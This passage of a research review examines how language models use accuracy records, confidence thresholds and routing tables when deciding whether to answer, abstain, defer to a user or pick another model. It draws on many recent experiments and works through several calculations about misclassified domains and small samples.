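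Under this rule, a right answer given with 90% confidence earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99% confidence, a right answer earned only 5 more points, but a wrong one lost a total of 187. A model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, so a long run of losses is a sign of overconfidence.

The researchers then placed a replay of the quiz before each new question. It listed the model's choice, confidence and score in every round, along with its accuracy and average confidence so far and a label such as "overconfident". The new questions came from three other benchmarks, covering academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics. The next table shows the effect of the replay alone, averaged over the three benchmarks. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

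| Model | Calibration gap, without and with the replay | AUROC, without and with the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 → 47 points | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 → 41 points | 0.56 → 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16 → 15 points | 0.72 → 0.69 |
| o3-mini | 10 → 8 points | 0.72 → 0.68 |

The gap narrowed in all four models, but only slightly. Discrimination improved in the two models that had been little better than chance and got worse in the two that had been reasonably good. In the two that got worse, the replay may have lowered confidence generally and blurred distinctions the models had been making.

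The full method, which combined the replay with an instruction to reason step by step, cut the average gap from 31 points to 13. Most of the reduction came from the reasoning instruction, which cut the gap to 17 points on its own. Adding the replay removed the other 4 points, while the average AUROC slipped from 0.69 to 0.68. The replay of past overconfidence therefore made a model's stated confidence more realistic even when the model reasoned first, but on average it did not make that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

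A bare percentage might work better or worse than this replay, which contained 50 individual outcomes and an explicit verdict as well as the accuracy figure. Fang and colleagues did not test these parts separately. The quiz also used trick questions that were harder than the questions that followed, so a model that did badly on it might have become less confident even about simple arithmetic. An accuracy table with named domains would at least show which kind of question each figure applies to.

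### Past results that resemble the question

A record seems more useful for telling cases apart when it consists of results on similar questions. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) had one model judge whether another model's answers to exam questions were right. In one condition, a search program found the five past questions and answers most similar to the current question and answer and added them to the prompt, with each past answer marked correct or incorrect.

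With these examples, Qwen3-32B's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.80 when it judged Gemma 3 27B's answers and from 0.83 to 0.86 when it judged Llama-3.1-8B's. Its calibration gap also fell from about 16 points to 12 for Gemma's answers and 10 for Llama's. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit, and its AUROC fell slightly for both sets of answers. Using a record this way may require a fairly capable model, because the model has to work out why earlier answers failed and whether the same reason applies to the new one.

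The examples may also have helped because they contained whole questions and marked answers, which could have taught the judge something about the subject. A row reading "local tax rules: 38%" has no such content. Five marked answers about property-tax deadlines might therefore improve a model's decisions more than the percentage for the whole domain, but they would make the prompt longer for every question.

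The judge was also given another model's record, not its own. That may not matter much for estimating accuracy, because Xiao and colleagues found that models generally predict their own correctness no better than an unrelated model does. It could matter more in a dispute, because in the experiment with an invented adviser, Gemma 3 12B was less likely to change an answer presented as its own.

An operator can also use past results to train a separate checker. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained one on 8,000 marked answers from Qwen3-14B and used it to decide which new answers to release. On trivia questions, the checker released answers to 31% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence released answers to 20%, and 23% of those were wrong. Releasing more answers by loosening the filter would normally let through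 more errors, so the checker must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a different set of factual questions, however, the checker scored worse than never answering.

### Telling a model the chance that its answer is right

In all of these experiments, the model has to turn a record into an estimate before it can act. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes a test without that step. The author, Dongsun Moon, showed each model a question with the model's own earlier answer and stated the probability that this answer was correct. The prompt also gave a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile only if the probability was above a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. To choose between giving the answer and abstaining, the model only had to compare the two numbers.

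Moon used 50 questions, seven stated probabilities from 20% to 95%, and 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The next table shows how the final version of each model behaved at a threshold of 75%. The percentages in the middle columns come from curves Moon fitted to the models' choices. The last column shows how much weight the stated probability had relative to the model's own estimate for the same answer, which Moon measured separately by asking whether the answer was true.

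| Model | Gives its answer when told it is 20% likely to be right | Gives its answer when told it is 95% likely to be right | Weight on the stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13% | 91% | 92% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 34% | 76% | 51% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 61% | 90% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 49% | 58% | 35% |

Only OLMo 3 followed the chance of being right stated in the prompt fairly closely. Tulu 3 usually answered even when the stated chance was one in five, and OLMo 2 hardly reacted to the figure. Low figures caused the worst errors in Tulu 3, as they did when other small models were told that an adviser was nearly always wrong.

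The models responded even less to the threshold. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have raised the stated probability at which OLMo 3 switched from abstaining to answering by 40 points, but this switching point rose only 13 points, from 55% to 68%. Tulu 3's fell from 11% to 5%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A model that can interpret a figure such as 80% may therefore still not act differently when a mistake becomes more serious.

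The models did better when the problem was abstract. Moon repeated the test without any question or answer, telling the model only that it had a candidate answer with a certain probability of being right. The average score rose to 0.18, and the scores for the three versions of Tulu 3 rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. This version used only one prompt for each combination of numbers, but the difference suggests that seeing the actual question and answer, as a model always does in a dispute with a user, interfered with a comparison the models could partly make.

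Some larger models used the stated probability better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31, on 20 questions each. But when these two models judged their own answers without a stated probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by only about 3 points. Using a probability and estimating one therefore appear to be separate abilities, and an accuracy table could help a model that can use a probability but can't estimate one.

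The prompt's wording affected abstention much more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An operator who adds an accuracy table and an invitation to abstain at the same time could easily attribute the invitation's effect to the table.

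Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with four different thresholds. The trained model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when the prompt began by asking for a reply of a few words, it answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. A developer who trains a model to use accuracy figures would need to check that it still uses them after ordinary changes to the prompt.

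Nobody has published this test on frontier models. Kalai and colleagues, whose scoring rule Moon used, found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. The models had to estimate their own chances of being correct, so it is unclear whether they misused the threshold or were overconfident.

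### When the figure and the model's confidence disagree

A reliability figure given to a model has to influence behaviour that the model's own confidence already guides. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option questions, then presented the same questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave the options in the first round, predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

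To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers directly changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B. They compared the model's internal activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer and questions where it nearly abstained. Adding the difference to its activity raised its confidence, and subtracting it lowered its confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence most and 7% of the time when they raised it most. Most of the effect came from shifts in confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, rather than from a change in how much confidence the model required to answer.

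A model that uses its internal confidence to decide when to abstain does not necessarily abstain on the questions it would get wrong. When GPT-4o was allowed to abstain, its right answers fell from 63.7% of all questions to 30.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4%. Abstaining therefore removed 63% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. The prompt had encouraged abstention by including a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

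The researchers also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which shows how the models weigh their own confidence against a number in the prompt. If a model weighs the two equally, one extra point of confidence should offset one extra point of threshold. In DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, one point of confidence offset 1.05 points of threshold. The figure was 1.80 in GPT-4o, 1.49 in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.66 in Gemma. GPT-4o was also much too cautious overall. At 80% confidence, it should have answered under any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was 46%.

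Even these weights depend on the prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%.

A threshold, however, is an instruction rather than a claim about the model's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues never told a model how likely it was to be right, so their results can't show whether being told this would override its confidence. Moon's weights are the most direct evidence on that question, and they differ by model. The stated probability accounted for 89% to 98% of the combined influence in the three versions of OLMo 3, and for 42% to 55% in the versions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. In OLMo 2, the response to the stated probability was so weak that its share means little.

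How much a model should rely on a stated figure depends on what the figure measures. Moon's prompt gave the probability that one answer was right, so the model should have relied on it completely. A row in an accuracy table gives only the average for a domain, which the model should adjust for its confidence in the particular answer. If the models treated a row's 94% as they treated Moon's figures, OLMo 3 might skip that adjustment, while Tulu 3 might happen to give its own confidence roughly the right weight.

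Researchers could settle this by first measuring the model's confidence in each answer, then varying only the figure in the row. A model that used the table well would give up its answers more readily when the figure was low, and within the same row it would give up low-confidence answers first. The experiments so far give more reason to expect the first effect than the second.

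## Systems that put performance tables in front of a model

Several recent systems give a model a record of other models' past performance to help decide which of them to use or trust. No user objects in these systems, so they don't test whether a model keeps its position or gives in. But they use real performance figures, and some of the researchers also tested a simple program that applied such figures without a model reading them. That comparison is relevant to an operator deciding whether to show a model an accuracy table or have code apply it.

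### What a model adds to a table

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose which of eight models, including itself, should handle each of 2,919 coding tasks. They had already run all eight models on every task, so they could score any set of choices. The tasks fell into nine categories, such as bug fixing and test generation.

In one version, Sonnet's prompt listed each model's average score in each category on 7,080 other tasks. These scores differed enough to be useful. In test generation, for example, Qwen3-Max scored 82.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall, scored 39.2%. The next table compares Sonnet's choices with simpler ways of choosing.

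| How the model was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best model for each task, known in hindsight | 57.00% |
| Sonnet, given the category statistics | 47.74% |
| Fixed rule: the best past scorer in the task's category | 47.50% |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.83% |
| Sonnet, given short descriptions of the models | 41.41% |
| Sonnet, also told the task's category | 41.18% |
| Random choice | 38.75% |

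The statistics raised Sonnet's score by 6.33 points, which is about 41% of the distance to the ceiling. Telling Sonnet the category alone did not help, so the improvement came from the statistics.

But the fixed rule did almost as well, and it is only a lookup. Sonnet had the same statistics and could also read each task, yet it beat the rule by just 0.24 points, or about seven tasks. Sonnet also cost more, about $28 for the whole test compared with $13 for the rule.

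This result counts against the idea that a model can improve on a table by considering the particular case. Zhou and colleagues calculated that knowing a task's category removes only about 27% of the uncertainty about which model is best for it. The rest depends on details such as the algorithm or programming library involved. Sonnet could read those details but gained almost nothing from them overall.

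The table itself may also help other routers less. Without statistics, Sonnet scored about the same as if it had given every task to itself (41.3%). Five of the other models scored between 45.4% and 46.9% when routing from the same descriptions, so they had less room to improve with a table. Opus was the worst router, at 39.3%, although it was the best at the coding tasks. The prompt also included an instruction to choose cheaper models where quality was comparable, which may have lowered some of these scores.

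*BaRe-Mem* makes a similar comparison. A lead model assigns the parts of a multi-step question to workers and tries another worker when a report fails a check. Ranking the workers by their past successes raised the share of questions completed by at least 4 percentage points for each of six lead models, compared with letting the lead model choose without a record. The BaRe-Mem method, which estimates each worker's reliability on the particular sub-task, raised it by another 1.8 to 4.9 points. Considering the particular case did help here, but a statistical program made those estimates, not a model reading a table.

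### How much history a record needs

Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Roundtable Policy*, gave a model a performance table and let it combine answers instead of choosing one. Nine models answered questions in nine subjects, mostly from materials science. A committee of other language models graded each answer from −100 to 100 and gave an uncertainty range for each grade. Over many rounds, these grades built up a table of each model's record in each subject, including the uncertainty. For a new question, another model, the aggregator, read the table and all nine answers and wrote a single answer.

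The combined answers beat the best single model by 1.4 to 6.2 points in eight of the nine subjects. In biology, the combined answers scored 47.6, and eight of the nine models did better on their own. Yao and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty and disagreement among the models, and note that combining answers can't correct an error the models share.

The experiments varied the number of models, the strength of the aggregator, the amount of history in the table and the way the table recorded scores. History had the largest effect, and results kept improving as more was added, up to the largest amount tested. With only one round of grades, the combined answers were worse than those of the average single model. A single grade is weak evidence of how good a model is at a subject, but the aggregator apparently relied on it. Including the uncertainty of the scores helped a little, which is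 another reason to give counts as well as percentages in an accuracy table.

The final scores warrant some caution because the same kind of committee graded both the answers behind the table and the combined answers. The aggregator could have done well by favouring models whose style the graders liked. Yao and colleagues had four small models regrade the results, and their method still came first or second of the four compared.

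Mixture-of-Agents, an existing method that combines models' answers through a network of models without a performance record, improved on the average single model by 13.4%, compared with 13.0% for the method with the table. The main advantage of the table was therefore that it achieved a similar improvement with fewer tokens, about 5,400 per task compared with about 15,300 for Mixture-of-Agents.

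The amount of history needed also depends on whether a statistical program or a language model uses it. BaRe-Mem's statistical program improved clearly after learning the correct outcome for fewer than 1% of questions, or about 170. Models that read a few past results directly had less consistent results. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the statistics with three past tasks and all eight models' scores on each, Sonnet's score rose to 45.5%, from 41.4% without any record. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best router without a record, fell from 46.9% to 45.4%.

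### When every adviser is unreliable

A performance table can show which source is best, but the best source may still be worse than none. BaRe-Mem deals with this problem directly. A central model can consult six advisers, all of them smaller open models, and the system estimates how reliable each of them is on the current question:

1. The central model answers the question on its own, and each adviser answers it too.
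2. Software reads the central model's internal activity as it processes the question with each answer. This gives a numerical description of the question and of the answer.
3. A statistical program uses these descriptions, and the identity of whoever gave the answer, to estimate the probability that the answer is right. Every source starts at 50%.
4. When the correct answer becomes known, the program updates its estimates. Early results change them more than later ones do.

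An adviser can therefore have a high reliability estimate on one kind of question and a low one on another, without anyone defining the domains in advance. The same procedure estimates the central model's reliability.

The system uses the estimates in two ways. One is to reduce the influence of weaker advisers by changing the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text affects what the model writes. If *p* is an adviser's estimated reliability and *p*ₘₐₓ is the highest estimate among the six, the system multiplies the attention weight on that adviser's text, before the weights are rescaled, by

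(*p*/*p*ₘₐₓ)^*γ*,

where *γ* sets the strength of the effect. With *γ* at 1, an adviser rated at 40% gets half its usual weight if the best adviser is rated at 80%. The model never reads the estimates as text.

The other use is to decide whether the model should consult the advisers at all. The program estimates from past outcomes how accurate the model is with trustworthy advice and how much bad advice lowers its accuracy. It combines these with the model's estimated accuracy without advice to calculate a threshold that Kawada and Kellis call the reliability frontier. As long as good advice raises accuracy and bad advice lowers it, the program lets the model consult only if the best adviser's estimated reliability reaches that threshold. Suppose good advice brings the model to 85% accuracy and bad advice lowers its accuracy by 20 points. If the model is right 65% of the time without advice,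 the best adviser must be at least 50% reliable. If the model is right 80% of the time without advice, the threshold is 80%.

The researchers tested the system by replacing a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. They also tested a version that kept the attention weights but always made the model consult the advisers. The next table gives the accuracy of Phi-4, one of the central models, on the harder set of benchmarks.

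| Share of advice replaced | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 alone | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| With advice, no memory | 65.8% | 57.9% | 48.3% |
| With advice and memory, always consulting | 71.3% | 65.6% | 52.0% |
| Full BaRe-Mem | 71.2% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| How often full BaRe-Mem consulted | 85% | 71% | 18% |

The two versions with memory differ only in whether the model may answer alone. They did equally well with the original advice, so the attention weights provided all of the benefit there. When all the advice was misleading, the full system did 13 points better because it could answer alone.

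The attention weights can't show that every adviser is unreliable, because they only compare advisers with one another. If all six have an estimated reliability of 20%, they tie for best, and the model reads all of them at full strength. In that case, Phi-4 did 11 points worse than it would have without advice. Similarly, the small models in Guo and colleagues' experiment kept following sources described as nearly always wrong. Phi-4 received no such description, though, and might have resisted the advice better if its prompt had included the estimates.

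The decision to answer alone worked even though the program overrated bad advisers, putting their reliability at around 20% when they were almost never right. The overestimate comes from the formula that turns the program's predictions into probabilities, which in a simple case levels off at about 16% however often an adviser fails. The error did little harm because the program only had to decide whether consulting was better than answering alone, and a rule with a 50% threshold makes the same decision at 20% as at 2%.

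### Questions unlike those in the record

A performance record is most useful for questions that resemble the ones it came from. *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a record helps with other questions. A router had to choose between GPT-4o, which answers quickly, and a much slower agent that can search the web and use other tools. If only one system answered correctly, that system was the right choice. If both did, the right choice was GPT-4o, the faster one, and if neither did, it was the agent.

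The router's memory held 87 questions, each with both systems' answers and response times. For each new question, a search program added the most similar entries to the prompt. The entries did not record which answers were right, so the router had to judge that itself. In a third version, the prompt also included a rubric, a fixed set of steps for comparing the old answers and response times.

The next table shows the routers' scores without the memory, with the memory, and with both the memory and the rubric. A perfect router would score 1.

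| Router | The 87 questions in the memory | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.48 → 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.26 → 0.54 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 → 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.58 → 0.42 → 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.52 → 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.51 → 0.56 |

The memory helped all three routers with the questions it contained. On unfamiliar questions, it helped GPT-5 but made Gemini and Claude worse, perhaps because they followed the nearest old case even when it was not very similar. The rubric reversed most of Gemini's loss and all of Claude's, but neither did better than with no memory.

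The smaller differences may be noise, because elsewhere the paper gives different scores for what appears to be the same test with the rubric: 0.61 for Gemini and 0.47 for Claude. GPT-5's improvement is larger and so more convincing, although GPT-5 also had the most room to improve.

Good routing was still useful. On unfamiliar questions, Wang and colleagues' full system answered 77% correctly and took 92 seconds on average. GPT-4o alone got 64% right in about 5 seconds, and the agent alone got 87% right in 232 seconds.

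Fixed rules have more serious trouble with unfamiliar questions. Zhou and colleagues also tested 176 tasks that required a model to work through a whole software project. None of the table's nine categories covered these tasks, so the rule of using the best model in the category could not be applied. A program that copied the best choice from the most similar old task solved 14% of them, while random choice solved 31%.

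The full system did much better, at 62.5%. It combines a small trained model with fixed rules, and both use the category statistics and the ten most similar past tasks. After each task, a program tests the code that the chosen model wrote and adds the result to the record, so the system can learn about new kinds of tasks. On the original 2,919 tasks it scored 49.98%, also better than either Sonnet with the table or the fixed rule. Always using GPT-5.4 would still have been better for the software projects, since that model solved 75% of them by itself in a later run.

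### Showing the table or enforcing a rule

Yao and colleagues' results give some support to showing a model the table so that it can weigh the details of a case. Their aggregator could combine the sound parts of several answers, while a lookup could only have picked one answer. But the voting methods they compared it with did not use the table, and a program that did might have performed closer to the aggregator. When Zhou and colleagues compared a model with a program that used the same figures, the model's advantage was negligible.

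The argument for a rule in code is that an operator can predict and test what it will do. In the invented history row where users challenged 33 answers, the model was right 19 times, the user 11 times and neither 3 times. The operator can tell from this record alone that always keeping the model's answer would have left 19 right answers, and always accepting the user's would have left 11.

Letting the model decide could turn out better or worse than having it always hold to its answer, which would leave it with 19 right. If it accepted 9 of the 11 correct objections and gave up 3 of its 19 right answers, it would end with 25 right. If it gave up 12 of its right answers instead, it would end with 16. The operator has to run the model on many disputes to find out which result is closer to the truth, and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

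However, a rule's performance depends on the quality of the number it uses. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that relies on models' stated confidence instead of a measured record. Several copies of a model discuss a problem, and a program gives the next turn to whichever copy is most confident in its answer. With copies of Gemma 4 31B, this rule picked correct answers less often than random choice, by 5.6 points on one benchmark and 11.2 on another. With gpt-oss-120b on olympiad mathematics, it was less than a point better than random choice.

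A number can also be informative without helping with the decision at hand. Jiang and colleagues trained a program to predict which of gpt-oss-120b's answers were correct, and its predictions were much better than the model's stated confidence (an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.72). Yet it was no better at choosing between the available answers, because its most useful predictor was the length of the discussion so far, which was the same for all of them. A rule based on a single row of an accuracy table has the same limitation within its domain.

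Zhou and colleagues' result is also limited evidence about how models handle disputes, because choosing a model for a coding task is easier than judging one's own disputed answer. Sonnet had no earlier choice to defend, and nobody was pressing it to choose a particular model. Its table also had a figure for every option, so it could do well by choosing the highest, whereas an accuracy table has no figure for the user's accuracy. A model that uses a table well to choose between models could therefore still misuse one when a user insists that the model is wrong.

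An operator can split the decision between the model and the code. In BaRe-Mem, code determines whether the model sees the advice, and the model decides how to use any advice it sees. The same division could work for objections. The program could apply its rule to objections that come without a reason, and pass those that come with a source or an argument to the model, together with the relevant row of the table. The operator would then need to test the model's judgement only on objections that give a reason.

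## Wrong categories, small samples and outdated figures

A model or program that applied an accuracy table perfectly would still decide badly if the figure it received was wrong for the question. This happens most directly when the domain classifier picks the wrong row.

### Questions in the wrong row

Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions in domain A and 50% in domain B, and a fifth of the questions that the classifier labels A really belong to B. The model's accuracy under that label is then

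0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

If a user who is right 90% of the time disagrees with the model on a yes-or-no question labelled A, the model's answer seems 68% likely to be right based on the 95% figure, so the model should keep it. With the correct figure of 86%, that likelihood falls to 41%, and the model should accept the user's answer instead.

The misplaced questions also cause 47% of the disagreements between the model and the user, although they are only a fifth of the questions. This assumes that the user is right 90% of the time in both domains and that the two parties' errors are independent, so they disagree on 14% of the real A questions and 50% of the misplaced ones. A model that could tell the two kinds apart would keep its answer on the real A questions and defer to the user on the misplaced ones, which would give the right answer in 78% of disputes. Always keeping its answer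 would be right in 41% of disputes, and always deferring in 59%. Replacing the 95% with 86% moves the model from always keeping its answer to always deferring, because the user is right 90% of the time, and this closes only about half of the gap between 41% and 78%.

An operator can make that correction by grading a random sample of the answers labeled A, without finding out which questions the classifier misplaced. A figure from a published exam lacks this correction because the exam's writers, not the operator's classifier, sorted the questions by subject.

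The correction holds only while the mix of questions stays the same. Suppose that B is local tax, and that tax questions quadruple before a filing deadline while A questions stay level. If the classifier still mislabels the same share of tax questions as A, half of the questions labelled A now belong to B, and accuracy under that label falls to 72.5% even though neither the model nor the classifier has changed.

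### How often classifiers choose wrongly

An error rate of about a fifth is realistic for a model that sorts messages into categories. *ShareChat* (2025), which collects real conversations with five chatbots, used Llama-3.1-8B to sort users' messages into 24 topics. The model was right on 82 of 100 messages that two researchers had labelled by hand. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (Johnson and Lee, 2026) tested how well models sort requests into six types, such as simple coding and complex reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B, which is small enough to run cheaply in front of a larger model, was right 78% of the time, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 was right 83% of the time.

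These error rates are for all the questions together, and a single label can be wrong much more often, especially if its subject is rare. Suppose 200 of 9,200 questions are about local tax, and the classifier recognises 90% of them but also gives the tax label to 2% of the other 9,000. It then gives the label to 180 tax questions and 180 others, so half of the tax labels are wrong. This is the same problem as in the disease test, with the label in place of the positive result.

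Some questions have no single correct row in a table of reliability statistics. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people sorted 100 requests for advice into seven topics and agreed on 76% of them. A language model agreed with each person on 67%. With 25 topics, the two people agreed on 73%, and the model agreed with one on 58% and the other on 60%. An operator who divides the table into more topics should therefore expect more questions to be put in the wrong row.

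Long prompts can be even harder to classify. *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU* (2026) reports a test of the domain classifier in vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source program that sorts requests before they reach a model. The researchers built 384 prompts from eight long Wikipedia articles and placed a technical question from the article's field at the start, middle or end of each prompt. The classifier identified the right field for 53% of them. It tended to label long articles as history because they contain so much narrative and so many dates. Cutting each prompt down to its most informative sentences raised the share to 61%. The classifier had labelled prompts built on the immune system article as history, but it labelled 77% of the shortened versions as health.

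The researchers designed these prompts to be difficult, so the 53% is weak evidence about ordinary short questions. But users do paste long documents. Someone who pasted a report on a drug's development and asked about its interactions with other drugs could trigger the history row of the invented table from the start, and the model would read 94% instead of the correct 81%.

### What a correct label leaves out

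Even a correct label describes a question only coarsely, but research on routers, which choose a model for each question, suggests that coarse labels can still be useful. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. On a pool of 20 small models, the leading methods scored about the same, and all came close to a simple rule that sends each dataset to the model that does best on it. Much of the gain from routing may therefore come from distinguishing broad categories, such as mathematics and code, rather than from judging individual questions.

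The routers did poorly where individual judgement was most necessary. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer, two of the leading routers picked a model that got it right less than a quarter of the time. (Random choice would have managed at most 15%.)

More data does not seem to help much. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best five differed by 0.2 percentage points on average, and even the best configurations were 11 to 29 points below a perfect router. Ten times as many training questions, larger networks and further training together raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. They argue that routers mostly learn which models are better on average, and that to predict whether a model will succeed, a router may have to see the beginning of the model's attempt.

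An accuracy table describes how well one model does in each subject, which is easier in one respect than predicting which of several models will do better. But if a question's wording is such a poor predictor of which model will answer it correctly, splitting "history" into 50 narrower rows may improve the table less than an operator would hope.

In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions, 100 in each of eight categories such as coding, mathematics and office work. They recorded which model the router chose for each question, then generated and graded that model's answer themselves. For comparison, they chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that matched the router's total cost.

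All 14 router settings scored below random choice, by 1.0 to 10.5 points. The shortfall was statistically significant for every setting except vLLM Semantic Router, which the auditors had fitted to their own training questions. The audit did not measure how often a router mistook a question's subject. Wang and colleagues think the main cause of the shortfalls is that the routers choose among too many mediocre models.

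Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one benchmark to the same model, so their choices depended on the kind of question and had little to do with difficulty. On a scale where +1 means that harder questions always go to stronger models and 0 means no relationship, no setting scored above 0.20. Within a single benchmark, most scores were indistinguishable from zero.

A row in an accuracy table also ignores differences in difficulty among the questions it covers. Wang and colleagues point out that a router trained on hard mathematics questions will learn to send every mathematics question, even a trivial one, to an expensive model. Likewise, if an operator measured the 38% on questions about obscure municipal deadlines, the model might treat a correct answer about whether wages are taxable as unreliable.

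Their analysis of the 26 models they graded suggests that this problem is general. They fitted the results with a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing in which the log-odds of a right answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The formula fitted well, and allowing for models' special strengths in particular kinds of question improved the fit only slightly. A low figure for a subject may therefore mainly show that the operator's questions were hard, and would rise if users asked easier ones. Difficulty is partly predictable, however. A predictor based on the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.29 to 0.53 within a benchmark, so an operator could in principle supply an estimate for each question instead of each subject.

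### Too few cases behind a figure

If a model got 18 of 20 questions right, its record is 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. That range is a 95% confidence interval calculated with Wilson's method, whose intervals contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. A user's accuracy of 85% would fall near the middle of the range, so the record isn't enough to determine whether the model should keep its answer or yield when that user disagrees. The next table gives the range for larger samples and for the challenged answers in the invented history row from earlier.

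| Graded answers | Share right | Plausible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87–93% |
| 19 of 33 challenged answers | 58% | 41–73% |

Halving the uncertainty range around an accuracy figure takes about four times as many questions. Users challenge only a small share of answers, so accuracy on challenged answers, the figure that matters most in a dispute, is based on the fewest cases.

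Finer domains make the figures less reliable because each domain has fewer questions. An operator who splits 400 history questions evenly into 20 topics has 20 questions in each. If the model's true accuracy is 90% on every topic, two or three of the 20 rows will probably read 100% by luck alone, and two or three others will read 80% or less. A model that trusted these rows would hold to its answers too firmly on some topics and give them up too easily on others. A language model can make this mistake even when the sample is extremely small, as when Yao and colleagues' aggregator did badly with a table built from a single round of grades.

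Adding imaginary observations, as in the rule for coin flips, can correct for this by pulling small rows towards the average of the broader domain. Suppose the domain's accuracy is 90%, and the operator adds 20 imaginary questions to each topic, 18 of them answered correctly. A topic with 12 right out of 20 then becomes 30 out of 40, or 75% instead of 60%. A topic with 3 right out of 5 also has a raw accuracy of 60%, but its estimate becomes 84% because five questions are weak evidence. With 240 right out of 400, the estimate would be 61%. The right number of imaginary questions depends on how much accuracy really differs between topics, which the operator can estimate from the larger rows.

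Doing this calculation before writing the table is safer than printing the counts and expecting the model to take them into account, because smaller models hardly did so when given summaries of coin tosses.

Graded answers can also provide less evidence than you would expect from their number. In their second experiment, Johnson and Lee sent 400 requests to each classifier, but these repeated the same 60 prompts, so they calculated their margins of error from 60 cases. With that many cases, a score of 78% is compatible with anything from 66% to 87%, a range that includes their 85% target for practical use. The 384 long prompts for vLLM Semantic Router came from only eight articles. An operator's 120 tax questions would similarly be weak evidence if most of them concerned the same three towns.

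### What should trigger a new measurement

Samani and Atkeson write that a reliability estimate holds only for the model, equipment and kinds of input that produced it. They recommend re-estimating reliability after each change and recording what changed, because several things often change together. For example, when one laboratory moved a system of language-model agents to a new 3D printer, the documentation given to the agents also changed.

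The obvious reason to update an accuracy table is a new version of the model, which may arrive under an unchanged name. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *What Can't Jev Decide?* that the public files for Kev-9B, an open model they tested, changed on 10 October 2026. On one set of questions, the new version gave the same answer as the old one only 82% of the time. An operator who downloaded the model by name after that date would have got the new version without choosing it.

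A new version makes some rows more inaccurate than others. If an update raises the model's ability by one unit on the Rasch scale in every domain, the 38% row should read 62%, the 81% row 92% and the 94% row 98%. The old tax figure would be 24 points too low and would lead the model to abandon many good answers, while the old history figure would still do little harm. If the operator can't measure everything again at once, it should probably start with the rows in the middle and at the low end.

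Reliability figures can also become outdated when something around the model changes. A new system prompt can shift accuracy, as the wording around the questions did for Llama-3-8B on *Know2Guess*. Giving the model web search would make its old record on tax deadlines nearly irrelevant. New users may ask harder questions or object for different reasons, which changes accuracy on challenged answers even if the model's first answers are as good as before. If the classifier is a language model trained to sort questions by domain, it needs retraining whenever the operator adds a domain, as Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues (2025) note in *Doing More with Less*. Even if the system and its users stay the same, a town may move its filing date, which makes both the model's old answer and the answer key wrong.

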